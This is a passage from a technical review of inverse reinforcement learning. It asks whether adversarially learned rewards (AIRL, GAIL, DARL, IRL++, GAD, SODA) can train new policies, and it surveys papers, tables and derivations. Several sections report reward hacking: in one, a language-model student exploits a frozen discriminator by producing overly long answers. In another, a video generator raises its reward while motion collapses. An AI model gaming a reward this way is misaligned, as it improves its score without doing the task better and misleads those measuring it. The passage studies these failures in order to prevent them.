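Fu and colleagues argued that AIRL is a form of maximum entropy IRL because its discriminator follows the same gradient. Ni and colleagues dispute this. The discriminator trains on a mixture of expert and learner samples, and Fu and colleagues correct for this with importance weights, which count some samples more heavily than others. Calculating those weights requires the expert's policy, which is unknown, so AIRL in effect uses its current estimate, exp(f). The weights are correct only if exp(f), the learner's policy and the expert's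 policy all match, which means training has already succeeded. Arenz and Neumann independently reached the same conclusion.

Ni and colleagues extend the criticism to the whole-trajectory method, where the weights use the cost model in place of the expert. The objection is correct, but it matters less for reuse than it might seem, because wrong weights make training take a different path from maximum entropy IRL without changing what a fully trained discriminator learns. A whole-trajectory discriminator learns the expert's distribution, and a single-step discriminator learns the expert's policy plus the state ratio. This ratio makes f depend on the learner, and better weights for the same single-step discriminator wouldn't remove it.

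The two papers disagree about whether AIRL minimises the *reverse KL divergence*, which is ln(p_L/p_E) averaged over the learner's behaviour. Arenz and Neumann hold that it does, and that AIRL is not really an adversarial method. If AIRL worked like a GAN, the discriminator would stay fixed while the learner trained, and the learner's reward would be f minus the log-probability under the *previous* policy. AIRL instead subtracts the log-probability under the policy being updated. This difference acts as a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. They argue that the penalty makes the learner's objective a lower bound on the negative of the divergence, so any improvement in the objective, however large, would bring the learner closer to the expert. They infer that a policy maximising f imitates the expert at least as well as the learner f was trained against, which would make f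 safe to reuse at any stage.

Ni and colleagues deny that AIRL minimises the reverse KL divergence, arguing that f is a function of the current policy. Their expression for f is the same as Arenz and Neumann's, apart from a missing logarithm. The dependence on the policy shows that f is not a stationary reward before convergence, although their own comparison of methods lists AIRL among those that recover one. It doesn't show that the learner fails to reduce the divergence. GAIL's reward also depends on the learner, and it still moves the learner towards the expert. With an exact discriminator, AIRL's reward at the start of a policy step is the log-ratio, and a small enough step along it lowers the reverse KL divergence.

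The guarantee for large steps, however, does not hold as Arenz and Neumann state it. Their bound needs a penalty for the divergence between the two policies, summed over all the steps of a trajectory. In the derivation they multiply this sum by 1 − γ, which turns it into an average per step and, with γ = 0.99, makes the penalty 100 times too weak. The error is visible in the walking robot example, where the new policy that shuffles 98% of the time earns 0.48 per step under f, including the entropy bonus. A divergence is never negative, so a lower bound on its negative can't be above zero. The new policy is also obviously a worse imitation than the learner that shuffled 5% of the time.

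The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. AIRL reduces the reverse KL divergence if its policy steps are small, as adversarial methods generally require, and f is a stationary reward only once the learner's state visits match the expert's. Retraining a policy from scratch is about the largest possible policy step, so the lack of a guarantee for large steps matters most when retraining.

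### Disputed explanations for poor transfer

Several groups later reported that AIRL rewards transferred badly to new environments, even after they replaced AIRL's original policy optimiser with soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that reuses stored experience and adds an entropy bonus. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute the poor transfer to the entropy bonus. They prove that a reward learned with SAC contains an extra term proportional to the expected log-probability of the next action. That term depends on the policy and, through it, on the original environment's dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains only on fresh data.

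The theorem is weak support for that explanation. It assumes that the expert maximises reward without an entropy bonus, while the learner has one. Fu and colleagues' proof assumes that both have the bonus, so the extra term cancels. Even under the theorem's assumptions, the term usually vanishes. With finitely many actions and one best action in each state, an expert without the bonus takes that action with probability 1, whose logarithm is zero.

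*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), a second paper from the same group, keeps the recommendation but gives a different reason for it. It attributes the problem to the variance of learning from stored data. Its calculation multiplies each update by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, and this ratio varies more as the policies diverge. But standard SAC doesn't use that ratio in its updates, so the calculation doesn't describe the algorithm it is meant to explain.

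Both papers also propose replacing decomposability with a condition on P, the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the best policy. They argue that AIRL can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if P minus the identity matrix has rank one less than the number of states. In their three-state example, decomposability holds but the rank condition does not, and recovery fails. The later paper treats P as random and proves that large random matrices almost always satisfy the condition. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIRL's framework is not the cause of poor transfer.

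That conclusion doesn't follow, because the rank condition is not sufficient. Suppose that, in each state, all actions have the same effect. Every state-only reward then explains the expert's behaviour equally well, yet P can still have the required rank. A reward can be identified only from differences between the effects of the actions the expert could have taken, and P averages over those actions. Random matrices are also a poor model of a robot or a maze, where each state leads only to a few nearby ones.

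The experiments in Zhang and colleagues' first paper are more informative than the theory. Zhang and colleagues learned rewards with either PPO or SAC, then trained new policies on those rewards with either algorithm. The five transfer tasks were three changes of maze, the ant with disabled legs and an ant with legs twice as long. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best in all five and came close to training on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC did badly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. These results support the recommendation, but they don't show what caused the difference, because PPO and SAC differ in several ways, including their use of old data.

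They also saved the reward at five random points in the last million steps of training, and new policies did consistently well on all of them. This is some evidence that an AIRL reward can stop changing with the learner's policy in practice, but the learner may have been changing very little that late in training.

Rewards learned with PPO gave weaker results when PPO, rather than SAC, trained the new policy. A retraining test can therefore fail because of the optimiser as well as the reward.

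## What happens when a new policy is trained on the finished reward?

Between 2022 and 2024, three groups learned rewards by adversarial training and then trained new policies on the final rewards in the original environment. In all three cases, the new policies mostly failed.

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) ran the test with very simple rewards in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*. They split the reward into a known part for completing a task and a hidden part for behaving sensibly along the way, so IRL has to infer only the hidden part. Their experiments use Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. One hidden reward is for moving the gripper at a speed close to 0.8, and the other is for keeping the sum of the absolute values of the arm's commands close to 3.

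An expert trained on both a known task reward and a hidden rule supplied 60,000 trajectories of one reaching task with one fixed target. Glazer and colleagues used AIRL and added the task reward to f inside the discriminator, so that f had to account only for the rule. The learner in the adversarial loop picked up the rule. A new agent then trained on the task reward plus the finished f. It completed the task every time but did not follow the rule, even though neither the task nor the target had changed. Two other tasks gave similar results.

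For the speed rule, the learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. This is weaker evidence than the failed retraining, because a harmless shaping term would also lower the correlation. During adversarial training, Glazer and colleagues scaled f by the learner's progress on the task, so it had little influence at first, whereas the new agent received it at full strength from the start. This difference probably didn't cause the retraining to fail, since a reward they learned from more varied demonstrations still worked despite the same change.

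In 2024, Sapora and colleagues tested a version of GAIL on simulated walking robots, using 100 expert trajectories for each robot. On the four-legged ant, the new policy's true return was negative. On the hopper, the walker and the humanoid, the new policies stopped improving well below the expert's level.

Luo and colleagues used only eight expert trajectories per robot in their 2022 experiments. Their GAIL learners achieved between 97% and 108% of the expert's return on four robots, but new policies trained on the finished GAIL rewards did not reach the expert's level on any of the four.

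A shortage of demonstrations can't be the main cause, because the failures occurred with 8 trajectories, with 100 and with 60,000. The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm doesn't explain all of them either. Glazer and colleagues used SAC, which did badly in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but the other two groups used PPO, which did well.

### What a reusable reward has to guarantee

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) calls a learned reward usable if a policy that optimises it also performs acceptably under the expert's true reward. The paper shows that several natural requirements don't guarantee this. For example, even if the expert's policy is optimal under the learned reward, other policies may be optimal too, and those may perform badly under the true reward.

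Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one doesn't help much, because real algorithms stop at policies that are close to optimal. Suppose a reward gives a robot 1 per step for walking like the expert and 0.999 for lying on the ground. The expert's policy is the only optimal one, but an algorithm that stops within 0.1% of the best return may leave the robot on the ground. Requiring the expert's policy only to be nearly optimal is even weaker, since more rewards meet that requirement.

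The condition that Lazzati and colleagues give instead covers every near-optimal policy. Take episodes of H steps, with rewards between −1 and 1. Let d_h(s, a) be the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step h, and let J be a policy's return under the true reward. Then

|J(expert) − J(new policy)| ≤ Σₕ Σₛ,ₐ |d_h(s, a) for the expert − d_h(s, a) for the new policy|.

If the right-hand side is small for every policy whose return under the learned reward is within ε of the best, then all of those policies do nearly as well as the expert, whatever the true reward is. This condition isn't necessary, because a policy may behave quite differently from the expert in ways that the true reward ignores.

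The reward trained against the late learner in the walking example fails this condition. The policy that maximizes this reward always shuffles, while the expert shuffles only 10% of the time, so the difference is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 per step, out of a possible 2. The constant reward that GAIL ends with after successful training also fails.

A reward that gave every policy roughly its true return would be safer still. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee such a reward from demonstrations in one environment, even when given the exact environment and expert policy. Some policy may visit none of the states that the expert visits. The demonstrations are then consistent with that policy having a true return of either 0 or H, so any estimate is wrong by at least H/2 in one of the two cases.

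The condition also suggests diagnosing a failed retraining test by scoring the new policy and the expert under the learned reward. If the new policy scores at least as well as the expert but does badly under the true reward, the learned reward is at fault. If it scores far below the expert, the algorithm has failed to optimise the reward, which may still be sound. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly divides the error when a reward is moved to a new environment into error from estimating the reward from the original demonstrations and error from solving the new control problem with limited data.

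### IRL++ and the evolved shaping term

Sapora and colleagues treat a wrong reward and a reward that is hard to optimise as separate problems. They propose IRL++ to address the wrong reward. It makes three main changes to adversarial training. First, the discriminator trains on a buffer of trajectories from all past versions of the learner, so that it keeps the signal it gave to weaker policies.

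IRL++ also trains five discriminators, each on data from a different learner, and uses their average as the reward. One discriminator may give a very high value to a state that its learner never visited, but the others were trained on different data and are less likely to make the same mistake.

Finally, the algorithm occasionally replaces the learner with a new random policy, and does so less often as training goes on. Without these resets, the learner may settle early into a narrow set of states, and the discriminator may overfit to them.

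Given enough training, new policies trained on the IRL++ rewards did much better than those trained on the plain IRL rewards. To find out which changes mattered, Sapora and colleagues added each component to plain IRL on the ant, and removed each from IRL++. The table shows the correlation between the learned and true rewards on states the learner visited, with five learners for each variant. Another component, L2 regularisation, discourages the reward network from overfitting.

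| Component | Plain IRL with it added | IRL++ with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Resets | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Buffer | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| L2 regularisation | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Resets mattered most, and on their own they did almost as well as the full method. This makes sense because a reset makes the discriminator handle an untrained policy late in training, as the finished reward must in a retraining test. A larger reward network lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.51 for IRL++ and from 0.14 to −0.02 for plain IRL, so the plain reward's problem was not a lack of capacity. The comparison covers only one robot and measures correlation rather than the success of a new policy.

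Training on the IRL++ reward was still slow on the walker and the ant. Sapora and colleagues therefore added a potential-based shaping term to speed it up. They used an evolution strategy to find the function of state, Φ, that defines the term:

1. Make 64 randomly altered copies of the current Φ.
2. With each copy, train a new policy from scratch on the IRL++ reward plus the shaping term.
3. Score each copy by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when the policy improves sooner. The curve shows the return under the learned reward, since the true one is unavailable.
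4. Move Φ towards the copies with higher scores, and repeat for 300 generations.

The evolved term improved retraining on all four robots. New policies matched or exceeded the expert on the hopper and the humanoid, and on the ant they scored thousands of points more than policies trained on the plain IRL reward. The evolved term also helped when the robots had different limb lengths or took a random action 5% of the time.

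In theory, the ideal Φ is the optimal policy's value function, the return that policy can expect from each state onwards. However, an estimate of the expert's value function helped on the ant but slowed learning on the other three robots. Sapora and colleagues suspect that such an estimate is accurate only in states that a strong policy visits, while a new policy needs guidance in other states. The evolved term avoids this problem but requires 19,200 training runs. Most of these runs cover only the early part of training, but the term is still practical only where simulation takes little compute.

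Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so its success on the hopper and the humanoid shows that the IRL++ rewards there were good enough and only needed to be easier to optimise. It doesn't show what was wrong with the plain rewards, because Sapora and colleagues added the evolved term only to the IRL++ rewards. They suggest that policies trained on the plain rewards may have been stuck in local optima, which would be at least partly a failure of optimisation. Evolving a shaping term for the plain rewards would have helped to show what was wrong with them.

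### Measuring what the discriminator has lost

Luo and colleagues tested the discriminators in a way that doesn't depend on whether a new policy can optimise the reward. They trained GAIL on the half-cheetah and saved the discriminator every five iterations. Separately, they trained a policy from scratch on the true reward and saved its behaviour from every stage, from very poor to very good. They then used every saved discriminator to score all of this behaviour.

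The early discriminators distinguished poor behaviour from the expert's well, but the late ones often could not, and they gave poor behaviour higher rewards than good behaviour. The network lost this ability as training continued against better learners. It had classified the same behaviour correctly earlier, so it had not lacked the relevant data throughout. Poor shaping is also an unlikely explanation, because shaping terms largely cancel over a long trajectory. This is the most direct evidence among the three studies that the reward depends on the learner, although it comes from one robot.

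DARL addresses this by averaging the rewards from saved discriminators. With one saved every five iterations over 500 iterations, the final reward averages 100 of them. In the walking example, averaging the two rewards gives 1.81 for striding and 0.90 for shuffling, which restores the sensible ranking. The ground would get the highest average reward only if the late discriminator happened to give it more than 3.6. The averaged reward still doesn't fully describe the expert, because a policy that maximised it would always stride and never shuffle.

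DARL also tries to remove information about the environment's dynamics. It encodes the state and action before passing them to the discriminator, and penalises the encoders for keeping information that helps predict the next state. On the half-cheetah, a reward from averaging alone could train a new policy in the original environment, but not in one with altered gravity. Averaging therefore seems to address the reward's dependence on the learner, while the encoders address its dependence on the dynamics. With both components, new policies reached the expert's level in the original environment on three of the four robots. On the hopper, the reward worked better without the penalty on dynamics.

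Luo and colleagues also measured *reward consistency*, the share of policy updates in which the learned return and the true return move in the same direction as a new policy trains on the learned reward. Guessing would give about 0.5. Under altered gravity, DARL scored 0.91 to 0.94 across the four robots. GAIL scored 0.26 to 0.70, GAIL with a replay buffer 0.33 to 0.75, and AIRL with a state-only reward 0.29 to 0.61.

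Averaging many discriminators may help partly by smoothing out their errors, but the early discriminators in DARL's average probably also contribute something that the late ones lack. In an ablation by Sapora and colleagues, averaging five discriminators from the end of plain IRL training gave a correlation of only 0.14 on the ant. A stricter test would compare DARL with an average of 100 late discriminators from separate training runs.

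### Failures without a discriminator

Retraining can also fail when the reward isn't adversarial. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied rewards learned from preferences. A learner produces short clips of behaviour, a person or program picks the better of two clips, and the reward model learns to give that clip a higher total reward. The learner trains on the reward model and then produces more clips. Unlike a discriminator, the reward model does not compare the learner with an expert, so its ideal values don't change as the learner improves. The learner affects the reward model only by determining which clips the model is trained on.

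For the half-cheetah, McKinney and colleagues generated the preferences from the true reward and varied how long the learner trained between rounds of clips. With the same number of comparisons, more training made the learner itself do better, but new policies trained on the finished reward did worse. In runs with 8 million training steps in total, most of the clips showed high-scoring behaviour, while clips from runs with 1 million steps covered the whole range of scores. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to good behaviour and gave poor guidance to policies that had just started training. They found no significant effect of this kind in their small environments with a finite set of states.

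One of those small environments has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the true reward is for staying in the inner room. The learner rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data on the outer one and sometimes assigned very high values to places there. Some new policies pursued these false rewards and earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original learner. The averaging hardly affected the original learner's performance, so testing only that learner would not have revealed the problem.

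A learned reward can be wrong outside its training data even when its training labels are perfect. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward models directly on the true reward values, using only an expert's behaviour, with no learner involved. In simple grid worlds, the models still learned something different from the true reward. Adding a second goal block distorted one model's outputs, although a policy trained on it happened to do well. The same model would have led an agent towards an object that destroyed the goal, giving a true return of zero.

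Given these results, a failed retraining test does not by itself show that a reward depends on the learner in the way GAN theory predicts, because missing data alone can cause a failure. The two explanations also overlap, since a learner that improves stops supplying data on poor behaviour. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. Better coverage and averaging can remove false rewards in states without data, but if the discriminator compares the expert only with the latest learner, the reward for shuffling will still rise whenever that learner shuffles too little.

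The half-cheetah experiment by Luo and colleagues is evidence against the idea that the discriminator never had the data, but it doesn't separate forgetting from the change in what the discriminator is trained to estimate. IRL++ doesn't separate them either, because its buffer both supplies data on poor behaviour and changes the comparison from the latest learner to a mixture of all past ones. A cleaner experiment would keep the discriminator's coverage of states the same and change only the learner it compares with the expert.

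### One reward shared across many tasks

Glazer and colleagues fixed their reward by varying the demonstrations. They trained experts on five targets for the same task and took 10,000 trajectories from each. Each target had its own learner, but all five learners shared one f. They then used the finished f to train new agents, either on new targets for the same task or on different tasks. The table shows the new agents' speed or action size as a fraction of the hidden rule's target, so 1 is ideal.

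| Task used to learn the reward | Speed, same task | Speed, other tasks | Action size, same task | Action size, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-wall | 0.93 | 0.25–0.43 | 0.91 | 0.43–0.60 |
| Button-press-topdown-wall | 0.82 | 0.21–0.50 | 0.91 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Drawer-close | 0.89 | 0.24–0.48 | 0.90 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Push-back | 0.88 | 0.20–0.25 | 0.90 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Coffee-button | 0.91 | 0.28–0.38 | 0.92 | 0.54–0.58 |

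Within a task, the shared reward worked well. It was trained on 50,000 trajectories, fewer than the 60,000 used for the reward that had failed, so the improvement came from more varied data, not more data. On other tasks the shared reward barely helped. The agents in the "other tasks" columns did about as well as agents in a later experiment that trained without any hidden reward, which reached about 0.40 of the target speed and 0.52 of the target action size. The poor transfer is surprising for the action-size rule, because that rule doesn't depend on the state. The reward network had apparently made a universal rule depend on the circumstances of one task.

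Glazer and colleagues then shared f across six tasks with five targets each, and tested it on a task not used to learn it. New agents trained with the learned reward reached an average speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for an expert trained on the true hidden reward and 0.32 for an agent trained on the task reward alone. For action size, the figures were 2.75, 2.95 and 1.57. The new agents also completed the task at least 98.9% of the time. The correlation between the learned and true rewards on the new task was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size.

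Glazer and colleagues' explanation is that a shared reward can't rely on coincidences that separate expert from learner in only one task. But several tasks also cover more states, and the shared reward has to work for many learners at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes made the difference. The method also depends on knowing the task reward. When they used a multi-task version of AIRL to infer the whole reward instead, its agents completed the test task only about two-thirds of the time and followed the hidden rules less closely than agents that had never received a hidden reward. Unlike their method, this version even had demonstrations of the test task.

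More recent work varies the environment's dynamics for a similar reason. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) build on the earlier result that a reward can transfer if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Because demonstrations are hard to collect, their method first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations where they would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove that the resulting reward transfers to any dynamics, and that the number of available environments doesn't affect the rate at which the error shrinks. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Lazzati and colleagues, which concerns demonstrations from a single environment.

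### Retraining tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent retraining tests have mostly examined rewards learned outside the usual adversarial loop. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) recovers a reward only in the final stage of its method. Control policies that used this reward had the best or nearly the best results in most settings on PointMaze, a navigation task, and Franka Kitchen, in which a robot arm does kitchen jobs. For two higher-dimensional tasks, the paper checks only whether the reward distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. This test is much easier than retraining, because a new policy may find behaviour unlike anything in either group.

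*IR³* (2026) reports a successful test with language models. A policy trained on a reward from its contrastive IRL method scored 4.41 under the true reward, compared with 4.55 for the expert and 2.15 for the baseline model. Fine-tuning directly on the expert's outputs gave 3.78. Direct preference optimisation, which treats the expert's outputs as preferable to the baseline's and doesn't learn a separate reward, scored 4.52, slightly higher than the policy trained on the IRL reward. The baseline model was already close to the expert, with a KL divergence of only 0.046, so the test provides little evidence about how well the reward would train a policy that starts far from the expert, such as a newly initialised robot policy.

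Whether a reward works for a new policy can also depend on how long that policy is trained. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method that adds a learned correction to a flawed reward. New policies trained on the corrected reward with different random seeds performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and pandemic response. With longer training, the pandemic policy improved further, but the glucose policy got worse once training went far beyond the number of steps used to learn the correction. Longer training brings a policy closer to the learned reward's optimum, so it can expose errors that don't appear in a shorter test. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair, which limits how far they can be optimised on the reward.

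## What happens when the reward is frozen while the learner keeps training?

A retraining test uses the finished reward to train a new policy from scratch. An experimenter can also freeze the reward and let the same learner keep training. That learner starts where the reward is most accurate, and a KL penalty can keep it nearby. If each episode is a single choice, a short calculation gives the exact result, which depends on the penalty as much as on the reward.

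### The best policy under a frozen reward

Suppose the discriminator is optimal at the moment of freezing. Let p_old(x) be the learner's probability of choosing x at that moment, and p_E(x) the expert's. The frozen log-ratio reward is r(x) = ln(p_E(x)/p_old(x)). The learner then looks for the policy p that maximises

Σₓ p(x) · r(x) − b · Σₓ p(x) · ln(p(x)/p_ref(x)).

The second sum is the KL divergence from a reference policy p_ref, and b is the weight of the penalty. The derivative with respect to p(x) is r(x) − b · ln(p(x)/p_ref(x)) − b. At the maximum it must be equal for all choices, because otherwise the learner could gain by moving a little probability from one choice to another. Solving for p(x) gives

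p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · (p_E(x)/p_old(x))^(1/b),

where ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to sum to one.

In the two-action example, the expert chooses A 80% of the time. Suppose the reward freezes when the learner chooses A only 20% of the time. The density ratio is then 4 for A and ¼ for B, and the formula gives these results:

| Reference policy (A / B) | Penalty weight b | Best policy (A / B) |
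|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% (the old learner) | 1 | 80% / 20% |
| 20% / 80% (the old learner) | 2 | 50% / 50% |
| 20% / 80% (the old learner) | 0.5 | 98.5% / 1.5% |
| 50% / 50% | 1 | 94% / 6% |
| 80% / 20% (the expert) | 1 | 98.5% / 1.5% |

In the first row, the learner recovers the expert exactly. With b = 1 and the old learner as the reference, the ln p_old terms in the reward and penalty cancel, leaving the negative KL divergence of the policy from the expert. Halving b is equivalent to doubling the reward, so the learner in the third row applies the correction twice. In the last row, the reference already matches the expert, and training on the frozen reward moves the learner away from the expert.

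A frozen log-ratio is therefore a correction to one particular policy. Anyone who reuses it needs to keep that policy as the reference and set the penalty weight to 1. The reward that Dai and colleagues derived, ln p_E, similarly needs an entropy bonus of weight 1. But an entropy bonus doesn't involve any earlier learner, so ln p_E is much easier for others to reuse.

In tasks with many steps, a penalty on actions doesn't cancel the part of the log-ratio that compares state visits. A language model can be closer to the one-step case, because if the prompt counts as the state and the whole answer as one action, the model doesn't affect which states occur.

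Under the formula, a small b also magnifies errors in the reward. If the discriminator overrates one answer by 0.05, the odds of that answer rise by about 5% when b is 1, but 148-fold when b is 0.01. A learner takes time to reach the best policy under its reward, so the harm may appear only after a period of real improvement.

### A frozen discriminator in language-model distillation

Distillation trains a smaller language model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an adversarial version, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), for teachers that provide only text, not probabilities. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a single score. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, learning to score the teacher's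 above the student's. The student then trains by reinforcement learning to raise the scores of its own answers.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) points out that with this kind of pairwise training, a sufficiently flexible score still ranks answers by the logarithm of a density ratio. The calculation above therefore applies to an ideal GAD discriminator that stops training.

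Chi and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, with 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. To test freezing, they proceeded in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers for one epoch, or pass through the data.
2. They froze the student and trained the discriminator for two epochs to tell its answers from the teacher's.
3. They froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores.

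After about 300 steps the student began to exploit the reward, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The teacher's answers to the test prompts averaged 329. In the GAD run, the student and the discriminator warmed up together for one epoch and then trained against each other for two. Chi and colleagues report that this run stayed stable for thousands of steps, with no sign of exploitation. (Their full schedule is about 2,400 steps, including the warm-up.)

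The GAD paper concludes that a reward that changes with the student is an advantage. Standard training from human feedback fits a reward model once and then freezes it, which allows *reward hacking*, where a model raises its reward without doing the task better. GAD's discriminator keeps training on the student's latest answers, so it can learn to give a new trick a lower reward. In the two-action example, the frozen reward still gives A +1.39 when the learner chooses A 95% of the time, whereas an updated discriminator would give it −0.17.

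This is a good argument for using a moving reward to guide a student. It doesn't show whether the final discriminator could train another student, which Chi and colleagues did not test. They also used a KL penalty that was weak on any plausible scale. They report a weight of 0.001, which isn't directly comparable with b because their reinforcement learning first rescales the rewards within each group of answers. A stronger penalty might have prevented the long answers in the frozen run.

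Answer length also changed somewhat under the moving reward. A student with 7 billion parameters averaged 345 tokens on the test prompts before distillation and 414 after GAD, further from the teacher's 329. Chi and colleagues also chose which checkpoints to report partly by whether the answers were an acceptable length.

### Freezing the reward and changing nothing else

The two discriminators in the GAD comparison had different training histories, so freezing was not the only difference between the runs. Wiliński and colleagues made a closer comparison with a much simpler discriminator, a logistic regression on eight features of an answer and the squares and products of those features. The eight features are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and length. Because the discriminator has so few inputs, they could see what it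 rewarded.

The demonstrations were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children. The student was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some runs began from the original model and others from a version fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The two runs in each pair started from the same student model and used the same procedure to fit the initial discriminator. One run then froze the discriminator, while the other kept refitting it to a mixture of the initial data and the student's recent answers.

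When training started from the fine-tuned model, the frozen discriminator gave positive weight to length and length squared. The student's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, compared with 532 in the demonstrations. When the discriminator was refitted, they grew only from 553 to 648. By the last measurement, the frozen discriminator rated the student's answers above the demonstrations in about 92% of comparisons. Under Lazzati and colleagues' condition, this suggests that the reward was at fault, not the optimiser.

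A separate language model judged the finished students against the original model. The table shows how often each student won, leaving out ties.

| Student's starting point | Discriminator's features | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | All eight | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original model | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

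The fine-tuned model had won 79.0% of its comparisons before any reinforcement learning, so training on the frozen eight-feature reward undid much of the earlier progress. Freezing made little difference when length was not among the features. It also did no comparable damage when training started from the original model, where answer lengths stayed close to those of the demonstrations.

The fine-tuned start was more vulnerable, possibly because so little was left to correct. The discriminator could hardly separate the student's answers from the demonstrations, so an ideal log-ratio would have been nearly flat. But when the KL penalty is weak (0.01 in these runs), even slight differences in reward can change the student's policy a lot. This explanation would also fit the last row of the two-action table, where a policy that needed no correction received one anyway.

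The results come from single training runs and one judge, so the exact percentages may not replicate. The refitted reward improved the fine-tuned student, but apparently not by making it imitate the demonstrations more closely overall. During the refitted run, the judge came to prefer the student's answers, even as a measure of the distance between the student's features and those of the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236.

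### When a moving reward also fails

*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports *reward hacking* in video generation with a frozen reward model. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a score for the amount of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28. The reward model had learned from preferences between pairs of videos, not from telling an expert from a learner, but it failed in a similar way to a frozen discriminator. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends updating the evaluator during training, but warns that the evaluator and the policy may settle into a new form of hacking that is harder to see.

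Su and colleagues then updated the reward model on the generator's latest videos, but this alone did not prevent the motion score from collapsing. The score was at first higher than before training, then fell to 17 by step 450. A lower learning rate only delayed the collapse, with the score reaching 19 by step 750.

The full method changes the generator's objective. For each prompt, the generator gains no further reward once its video scores as well as a real one, and a second term pulls the internal features of the generated video towards those of the real video. This version had a motion score of 87 at step 600, but that is a single checkpoint, earlier than the last measurement of the slower failed run, so it could still collapse later.

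Capping the reward at the expert's level addresses overshooting. In the two-action example, the expert earns an average of 0.83 under the frozen reward, and a learner that stopped at that average would choose A 80% of the time. With more than two actions, many policies can have the same average reward, so the cap alone wouldn't identify the expert's policy. This may be why Su and colleagues also needed to match features.

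### SODA and the case for a fixed comparison

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, question whether distillation needs a discriminator that keeps updating. They replace it with a fixed set of the student's answers, collected by having the student answer each prompt once before any training. The student is then fine-tuned on the teacher's answers as a warm-up. Finally, direct preference optimisation treats the teacher's answers as preferred and the student's original answers as rejected, with the warmed-up student as the reference policy.

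SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 student and test-set combinations, by an average of 0.9 points on a scale where 50 means parity with GPT-4o. For a 7-billion-parameter student, SODA took about 4 hours and GAD 40 on the same kind of hardware, and SODA used 27% less memory. The 0.9-point lead is weak evidence of better quality, because Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from its original paper and sampled their own students' answers differently. The time saving is too large for these differences to explain.

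When Chen and colleagues used another small model's answers as the rejected answers, instead of the student's own, the scores of two students fell from 49.2 and 49.1 to 48.0 and 48.2. Deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini led to even lower scores. SODA's training signal therefore depends on a particular learner, as GAD's does, but in SODA that learner is the untrained student throughout.

This looks at odds with the failures of frozen discriminators, and the formula makes it look worse. With unlimited data, the policy that minimises SODA's loss is

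p(x) ∝ p_warm(x) · (p_teacher(x)/p_base(x))^(1/β),

where p_warm is the warmed-up student, p_base is the untrained student and β is the penalty weight in preference optimisation. This is the frozen-reward result again, with a reference that differs from the policy in the denominator. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1, which raises the density ratio to the tenth power. In the two-action example, even a warmed-up student that already matched the teacher would end up choosing A practically every time.

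SODA probably works because it stops far short of that policy. It makes one pass through the preference data, and each pair has less influence once the student clearly favours the teacher's answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that this fading signal protects against over-optimisation. The student doesn't generate new answers during this stage, so it can't search for ones that a faulty reward model would overrate. SODA is good evidence that a fixed comparison can guide a small student most of the way, but it doesn't show that a frozen reward would be safe to optimise for longer.

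Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the rejected answers partway through training with fresh ones from the current student. Doing so at step 100 lowered the two tested students' scores to 48.5 and 48.1, and doing so at step 200 lowered them to 47.8 and 47.4. They explain that the student's newer answers are no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so the contrast is less useful.

The formula suggests a further reason. If the current student matches the teacher, the density ratio is 1 everywhere, and the best policy under the loss is the reference. Unless the reference is updated too, fresh rejected answers would pull the student back towards the policy it had at the end of its warm-up. The drop in scores is therefore weak evidence of how a continually trained discriminator would perform.

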